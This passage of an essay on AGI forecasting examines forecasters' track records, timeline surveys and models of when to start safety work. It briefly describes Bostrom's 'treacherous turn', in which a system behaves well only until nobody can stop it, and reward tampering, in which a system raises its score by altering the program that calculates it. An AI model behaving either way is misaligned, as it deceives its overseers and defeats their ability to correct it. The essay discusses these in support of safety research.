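A broader group of forecasters more often underestimated the pace of progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. One question asked how long a software task, measured by the time it takes a human, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8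 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

Benjamin Todd, who helped found the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic, since he estimated that things they expected in six months took six to eighteen months.

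Todd's forecasts were also too low, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. That August he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He now thinks that he gave too little weight to the faster trend that began in 2024, and that he was wrong to expect a wide gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas.

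According to Todd, the median respondent to the December 2024 survey of AI researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium-type problem in about 2054. If mathematicians accept the solution claimed less than two years after the survey, that estimate was twenty-eight years too late. It was also four years later than the date implied by the 2023 survey, even though researchers had become more optimistic about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

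Todd's comparison isn't an independent audit, since he chose the forecasts and is one of the people he scores. Not all of his results show forecasters underestimating AI, either. His forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' 2026 revenue may have been too high, and he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment and economic output. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario predicted that the largest AI company's revenue would be $38 billion in September 2026, when it was actually about $65 billion, but its writers judge that overall progress has been only 70–90% as fast as they predicted.

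Specific abilities can appear suddenly even when overall performance improves steadily, which makes forecasting harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of language models that became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are and don't know whether better methods will make them easier to foresee.

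### How far apart forecasters are in 2026

The surprises have led many forecasters to shorten their timelines, but their forecasts have not converged. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a median date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster says 2047. The question set a demanding threshold for AGI. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

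Those dates also assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Combining the two medians gives an approximate overall forecast:

- 0.8 × 25% = 20% by 2039
- 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050
- 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065

Without the condition, the 50% date would therefore fall between 2050 and 2065. Panelists also had to predict other panelists' opinions, and a panelist might think AGI will exist several years before most of her colleagues admit it. Critics had raised a similar problem with an earlier question from the same panel. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute had wrongly presented a figure as the probability of a scenario. The figure was the share of panelists that the average expert expected to choose that scenario, and the institute changed its report to say so after the criticism.

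At the other end of the range, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when there will be an "automated coder", an AI system that a company would keep for coding even if it had to dismiss its human software engineers instead. Their forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
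| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

One of their simpler methods starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If the present uplift is *u*, the uplift needed is *U*, and *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months, the wait in months is

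*d* × log₂[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If the uplift today is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study, it gives about 33 months. METR thought its estimates were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The largest uncertainty is probably whether the trend will continue until uplift reaches 20, and measuring today's engineers can't resolve that.

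The gap between late 2027 and 2050 exaggerates the disagreement, because an automated coder is a much lower threshold than the panel's AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is a better comparison. He gives a 50% chance of that by 2030, still twenty years before the panel's date, although his forecast doesn't include the panel's conditions about cost and agreement.

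Forecasters disagree partly about how much can be learned from test scores. Epoch AI says this is a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one of them doubts that high scores mean AI can replace workers, so benchmark results alone can't settle the dispute.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees disagreed about timelines, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at leading AI companies.

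Some researchers think AGI has already arrived. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years, 19% expected it within three to five years, and about 4% thought it impossible. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is easier to meet than the panel's definition. The sample is too small to show how common each view is among researchers.

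Of the same respondents, 52% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI either existed or was at most five years away, at least 18% held both views. They presumably expected the breakthrough soon, because AGI can't already exist if it still needs one. So someone can agree with Andrew Ng that human-level AI needs new ideas without thinking it is far off.

### What counts as a long timeline

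Experts now disagree over a different range of dates. In April 2025, Toner (2025) published an essay titled "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" in her newsletter, *Rising Tide*. Its opening, reproduced in *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, recalls an 8,500-word post from 2016 that defended Holden Karnofsky's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036, a bold claim at the time.

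In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord summarizes Toner's observation that many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. In the 2010s, that counted as a short timeline. Ord also reproduces a graph of forecasts on the website Metaculus. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI fell from about fifty years to about five.

A commenter on Toner's essay objected that this was true only of people she knew in technology circles. He described a room of computational physicists who had recently laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. One had replied, "not in our lifetimes". Later forecasts also persist, such as the expert panel's median of 2050. But people once treated the claim that AGI is at least thirty years away as the cautious default, and anyone who makes it now has to defend it against many informed people who expect AGI sooner.

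### What the record can and cannot test

The pooled forecast from 2016 gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it did not arrive. This is very weak evidence about whether 10% was a good estimate. Suppose one forecaster had given HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by then and another had given it 0.1%. They would have put the chance of it not arriving at 90% and 99.9%, so the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.11. If HLMI had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the first by a factor of 100.

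A set of milestones can test forecasters much better. Imagine six milestones that a pessimist about AI progress gave a 10% chance each of arriving by 2026, while an optimist gave each 50%. If four arrive, and the six outcomes are independent, the evidence favours the optimist by

0.5⁶ / (0.1⁴ × 0.9²) ≈ 190

Real milestones aren't independent, because one advance can make several of them arrive early. Progress in language models, for example, helped with both essays and mathematics. If a single advance were behind all four successes, they would count as little more than one surprise. The two milestones that didn't arrive support the slower forecast, so the factor against it would then be only about 1.5, which is slight evidence.

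A single milestone can still be strong evidence against someone who gave it almost no chance. The mathematics results that came earlier than forecast therefore count heavily against anyone who was confident in 2016 that such abilities were decades away. They count less against someone who expected AI to pass difficult exams but thought that doing a whole job required other abilities. Unless she says in advance which further abilities would change her mind, though, no result could count against her view. By contrast, the late arrival of laundry-folding robots is evidence against confident forecasts of fast progress in robotics.

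Holdren and Smith's judgement that AGI was "very unlikely" within twenty years can't be scored until October 2036. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, that would still be little evidence that they were right to give it such a low chance.

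## Does uncertainty favour starting now or waiting to learn more?

Someone who has no idea when AGI will arrive could start preparing now or wait for more evidence. Waiting saves money in the meantime, and later researchers will know more about the AI they are trying to make safe. But AGI could arrive before they finish.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a piece of preparation takes *L* years and helps only when it is complete. If people start now, they will be unprepared if AGI arrives within *L* years, and the chance of that is *F*(*L*). If they wait *D* years before starting, they will be unprepared if it arrives within *L* + *D* years. The delay therefore adds

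*F*(*L* + *D*) − *F*(*L*)

to the chance of being unprepared. Let *B* be the loss that the finished work would avert, and *K* the extra cost of starting now instead of in *D* years. Starting now is worthwhile on average when

[*F*(*L* + *D*) − *F*(*L*)] × *B* > *K*

*K* is usually smaller than the whole cost of the work, because people who wait still expect to pay for it later.

In this model, only the chance of AGI arriving between *L* and *L* + *D* years from now favours starting now. A fifteen-year project started today is no help if AGI arrives in ten years. But much real preparation does some good when half finished, and in those cases the chance of arrival before *L* years also favours starting now.

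The table applies the model to median answers from the 2016 survey that AI Impacts published. The values of *L* and *D* are only illustrations and match the years for which medians exist.

| Median answers | *L* | *D* | Chance of being unprepared, starting now | The same, after the delay | Added by the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, from people who named years | 15 | 25 | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
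| HLMI, from people who gave probabilities | 20 | 20 | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| Full automation of labor, from people who gave probabilities | 20 | 30 | 0.01% | 3% | About 3 points |

If the work would avert a loss a hundred times as large as *K*, starting now is worthwhile whenever the delay adds more than 1 point, which it does in every row. If the loss is only ten times *K*, the delay has to add more than 10 points, and someone who believes the full-automation answers should wait. So even the most sceptical answers in the survey can justify starting early if the loss averted is large enough relative to *K*.

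People usually put off a decision one year at a time rather than choosing to wait twenty-five years at once. On the gamma curve that roughly fits the HLMI medians, delaying a fifteen-year project by one year adds about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of being unprepared. The saving is also small, because *K* is now only the cost of starting one year sooner.

In the model, uncertainty can strengthen or weaken the case for starting now. The wait in the first row of the table would carry no risk if AGI were certain to arrive in exactly forty years. It adds 40 points only because AGI might come sooner. If AGI were certain to arrive in exactly twenty years, delaying a fifteen-year project by ten years would guarantee failure, but on the gamma curve that delay adds only about 15 points.

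### Advance warning

People who wait may not have to rely on a forecast if a warning sign appears before AGI arrives. Suppose the sign appears *W* years before AGI, and people take *r* years to agree on what it means and start work. They will finish in time if *W* is at least *L* + *r*. Anyone who can count on such a warning loses nothing by waiting for it, however likely AGI is to arrive early.

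If the warning might fail, let *q* be the chance that it comes early enough. People who plan to start after *D* years, or sooner if they get the warning, increase their chance of being unprepared by

(1 − *q*) × [*F*(*L* + *D*) − *F*(*L*)]

If *q* is 90%, the 40 points in the first row of the table shrink to 4, and the 3 points in the last row shrink to 0.3. If the threshold is 1 point, someone who believes the HLMI answers should still start now, while someone who believes the full-automation answers can wait.

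Rodney Brooks, the roboticist on the 2016 Stanford panel, expects plenty of warning. In an essay on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) complains that people imagine the future as Hollywood does, with one new invention in an otherwise unchanged world. In *Blade Runner*, for example, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that can pass for human. Brooks thinks superintelligent machines will come after many weaker ones, and that people will have adapted both the machines and the world by then. He writes that less intelligent, belligerent machines will appear long before any that want to destroy us, and that merely grumpy or annoying ones will appear before those.

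He also thinks new technology takes decades to spread. In 1987 a Munich team's van drove itself for twenty kilometres on a public freeway, and thirty years later self-driving cars were still not in general use. Some factories were still running PCs with software from 1990.

Slow adoption gives people time to prepare for the effects of AI on roads and in factories. It gives them less protection from a system that is already dangerous during testing. One of Brooks's own examples also suggests that there could be little warning. He wrote in 2017 that no program could understand one page of code as well as a student a month into a first programming course. By the end of 2025, AI could make about four-fifths of the software repairs in the SWE-bench Verified test. Those eight years are shorter than either lead time in the table.

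Weaker machines may also fail to reveal the problem. A system that people can easily switch off has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and that reason disappears once nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the resulting change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". If this can happen, years of good experience with weaker systems could make people less prepared. Brooks objects that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the harm it was causing. Russell's argument is compatible with this, since a system could understand the harm and still have an objective that gives it no weight.

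Oren Etzioni later argued for waiting. He compared certain signs of progress to the canaries whose collapse once warned miners of poisonous gas. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, replies that waiting for these signs works only if there is ample time between the signs appearing and AGI arriving. In the model's terms, Etzioni's argument requires *W* to be at least *L* + *r*.

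### Would anyone recognise the warning?

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that no sign will ever get people to agree that AGI is near. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but only 10% reacted when two actors in the room ignored the smoke. Nobody wants to panic over nothing, so people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, and they see others who also look calm.

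A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects impressive results before AGI but no equivalent of the alarm, because people will always be able to argue that a task was easier than it had seemed. After a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, researchers learned more about computer chess than about how close AGI was.

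He adds that even the people closest to an invention can fail to see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. Yudkowsky picked famous surprises, so these cases can't show how often insiders are wrong. He acknowledges that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years, but argues that an inventor who can't see how to do something feels much the same either way.

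Yudkowsky also describes a conference at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other said that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel's confidence about AGI didn't come from a model of future progress, because such a model would have made his question easy. But the least impressive thing AI can't do is by definition close to the limit of what seems possible, and someone could be unsure where that limit is and still have good reason to think that AGI lies well beyond it.

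Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well. Researchers polled in October 2026 disagreed about whether AGI had already arrived, so they probably would not have agreed in 2016 that it was ten years away. Evidence can still change minds without producing agreement, as the sharp move in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023 suggests. Yudkowsky had allowed for such shifts, but they mean that people who wait for evidence can act on it before everyone agrees.

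He wants anyone who prefers waiting to produce a schedule of what work should start when, and how long before AGI. He says someone without a schedule is just procrastinating. In MIRI's early years, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate next year when he asked again. People can easily keep putting off safety work in the same way, one year at a time.

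Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, they may leave people exposed to harm they could have prevented. They can ease the dilemma by agreeing in advance which evidence will trigger which measures. This reduces *r*, because they debate what a sign means before it appears. But it doesn't help if the measure takes longer to prepare than the warning allows.

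### Reasons to leave some work until later

Even without a warning, people might wait because the same work could achieve more later. Toby Ord made this argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), an essay on when to work on risks of human extinction and comparable disasters. He compares our view of the future to nearsightedness because the shape of a danger is harder to make out when it is further away.

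Ord imagines someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may find out that AI was not the main danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. If she had waited, she could have chosen better. Later researchers may also have tools that make the work easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

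In the delay model, better tools and knowledge shorten *L*. If ten years of general progress would cut a fifteen-year project to five years, people who wait ten years to start will finish at the same time as people who start now. If that progress would save only five years, those who wait will finish five years later.

Premature work can also discredit a field. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, warns that if a large effort gives the impression that AI is certain to arrive soon, and it doesn't, people may stop listening when the danger is more likely. He thinks researchers can guard against this. Doing so is easier if they say they are preparing for an unlikely case and don't reduce their forecast to a single year.

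Ord's argument about nearsightedness applies mainly to research on specific problems. Other work is worth more when people do it early:

- If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting its course sooner wastes less effort.
- Someone who acquires a skill early has more years in which to use it.
- An hour spent recruiting other people could, in Ord's estimate, produce a hundred hours of work later.
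- Some research has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next, so extra staff at the end can't make up for lost time.

Ord was least sure about the last of these. The business examples he knew of suggested that work needs to start at most a couple of years early for this reason, much less than the decades advocates of early work often mention.

He concluded that people concerned about existential risk should spend the next decade mostly on choosing priorities, building skills and attracting others, and leave most specialised research for later. He made an exception for technical research that helps people judge whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect or gives a new movement something to work on.

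Ord's conclusion depended partly on the poll by Müller and Bostrom. He took its 50% dates of 2040 and 2050 to mean that there were 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI would occur. But this treated the middle of the forecast as the arrival date, when a 50% date of 2040 leaves an even chance that AI arrives before then. In a postscript, Ord added a "major additional reason" for early research that he had learned from Owen Cotton-Barratt, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute.

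### Why early arrival deserves extra attention

If AGI arrives in fifty years, thousands of people may have worked on its safety by then, but if it arrives in ten, only people who are working on it now or will start very soon can help. Cotton-Barratt argues that an extra year of work does more good if AGI comes early, because less other work will have been done.

To compare the two cases, he assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is to within several powers of ten. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work *x*, so each extra unit of work raises that chance in proportion to 1/*x*. One more year of a researcher's work raises it about ten times as much when the total is 100 years as when it is 1,000.

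"Soon" in his model means within 20 years and "late" means 20 to 70 years away. The value of a little extra work aimed at early arrival, divided by its value when aimed at late arrival, is

(*p*ₛₒₒₙ / *p*ₗₐₜₑ) × (*n*ₛₒₒₙ / *n*ₗₐₜₑ) × (*r*ₗₐₜₑ / *r*ₛₒₒₙ)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work will be, and *r* is the total amount of work the problem will receive before AGI arrives. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the institute. The median estimates were 0.22 for the first ratio, 1.5 for the second and 10 for the third, which gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival is about three times as valuable as work aimed at late arrival, even though the researchers thought late arrival more than four times as likely.

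This first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that work attracts more work, so anyone who increases the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher permanently. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. The median estimate was that late arrival had received three times as much, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes work aimed at late arrival about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

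Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. The inputs are also very uncertain. Estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and with the lowest of them the first model would give 0.46 instead of 3.3. The results are therefore too uncertain to show which kind of work is better, but they do show that a low probability of early arrival isn't enough to dismiss work that prepares for it. Cotton-Barratt thought such work was probably getting too little attention, partly because people hate to look silly. If AGI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for that will almost certainly seem to have wasted her time.

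However, another essay, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, argues that work to make the future better, rather than to prevent AI takeover, may be worth more if AGI comes late. Such work achieves little if AI takes over. If AGI comes later, it will probably improve more slowly once it arrives, which should make it easier for institutions to respond.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* attempts to calculate a full spending plan for a single funder, who tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well by choosing how much to spend each year on research and on influence. This suits someone who controls the whole field's budget, but real funders control only a share of it, and one funder's spending may change what the others do.

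### Work that suits many dates

By 2026, Ord had shifted his emphasis. In his Forethought essay, he says that people can't wait for the uncertainty about dates to go away, because it will probably last until AI's transformative effects have begun. By then it will be too late for anything except "the most knee-jerk responses". He says a minister who picks whichever credible date suits her is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

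Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for AGI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much and neglect projects that take five years or more.

A project that takes *L* years, and is useless if AI transforms the world first, keeps a fraction 1 − *F*(*L*) of its expected value. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including the time to plan, sell, write and publish it and for readers to respond. He gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Writing it is better than doing something that has an immediate effect if the book would do more than 1.25 times as much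 good, provided AI does not arrive first. Ord's median date is 2038, so even a twelve-year project keeps about half its expected value.

A shorter timeline changes this a good deal. Daniel Kokotajlo gives a 63% chance that AI will match top human experts by January 2033. If AI that capable would make a project useless, a project that produces results in early 2033 keeps only 37% of its expected value, so it has to be about 2.7 times as good as the quick alternative. That is still possible. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, and guesses that a project taking five to ten years would remain the best one about half the time.

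Ord favours slow projects such as founding a research field, training students, doing foundational research and building an organisation. Their results can be useful even if the world changes a lot before AGI arrives. Ord points out that by 2035 other companies may lead the field, the United States will have had at least one change of president, and the main AI techniques may be different. Trained researchers can move to new problems after such changes, but a safety method that works only on one company's current models can't be reused. Similarly, an adviser who gave up her principles to gain influence with one government may find that it has lost power.

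Slow projects do badly if AGI comes very early. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 won't have finished it if AGI arrives in 2028. The useful work in that case is what existing staff can do with existing systems, such as testing them for dangerous abilities and planning for emergencies. So no single kind of work suits every date, and Ord advises the field as a whole to do a mixture. Each person can then choose the part she does best, without having to divide her own time between early and late arrival.

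### Was early safety work useful?

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun both doubted that anyone could yet do useful work on controlling such AI. If they were right, an early start would achieve nothing, however *F* was distributed. Their doubt is plausible. If asked in 1945 how to protect the world from computer hackers, Alan Turing might have recommended locking up the punch cards, which would not stop attacks over a network.

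Some problems depend less on the details of an AGI's design. Many AI systems learn by trying to increase a score, and a system can sometimes raise its score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that calculates it. Researchers could study this problem in 2015 without knowing how AGI would work, as long as they expected it to learn from some kind of score. If AGI turned out to learn in another way, much of their effort would have been wasted.

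One line of research from the 2010s did prove useful. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and two colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which *Timeline of AI safety* calls a landmark. Yudkowsky cited it the next year as an example of work that people could already do. One problem it described was how to train a system to do what people want when they can check only a small part of its behaviour. In 2017 Amodei and Christiano tested a solution with researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They trained one program to predict the choices, then trained the robot to do what that program rated highly. OpenAI later used the same basic method to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

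The researchers had tested the method on simulated robots and video games, and it later worked on chatbots that had not yet been built. This is good evidence against the claim that nobody can do useful safety work before knowing what future AI will look like. It is weaker evidence that the researchers needed to start early. Companies had a strong commercial reason to make chatbots follow instructions, so somebody might have developed the method a few years later anyway. The method also made chatbots more useful, which may have sped up AI development. It relies on people telling good behaviour from bad, which they may not be able to do with a system much more capable than they are.

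Ord's own example is AI governance, the study of how governments and other institutions should manage AI. When he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before his 2026 essay, Dafoe was trying to found the field and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Ord says it now has hundreds of practitioners, whom many governments want to hire. He had hoped for this growth in 2014. It takes time, because a government that suddenly wants experienced advisers can hire only people who started years earlier. But Ord is sympathetic to the field, and its size doesn't show how much it has reduced any risk.

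In 2020 MIRI reported that another early project, the main research programme it had begun in 2017, had largely failed, and it has since concentrated on warning policymakers and the public. Nobody could have known in 2017 which of these projects would succeed. A funder who wanted a good chance of having one useful method by the time ChatGPT was released had to pay for several and accept that some would fail.
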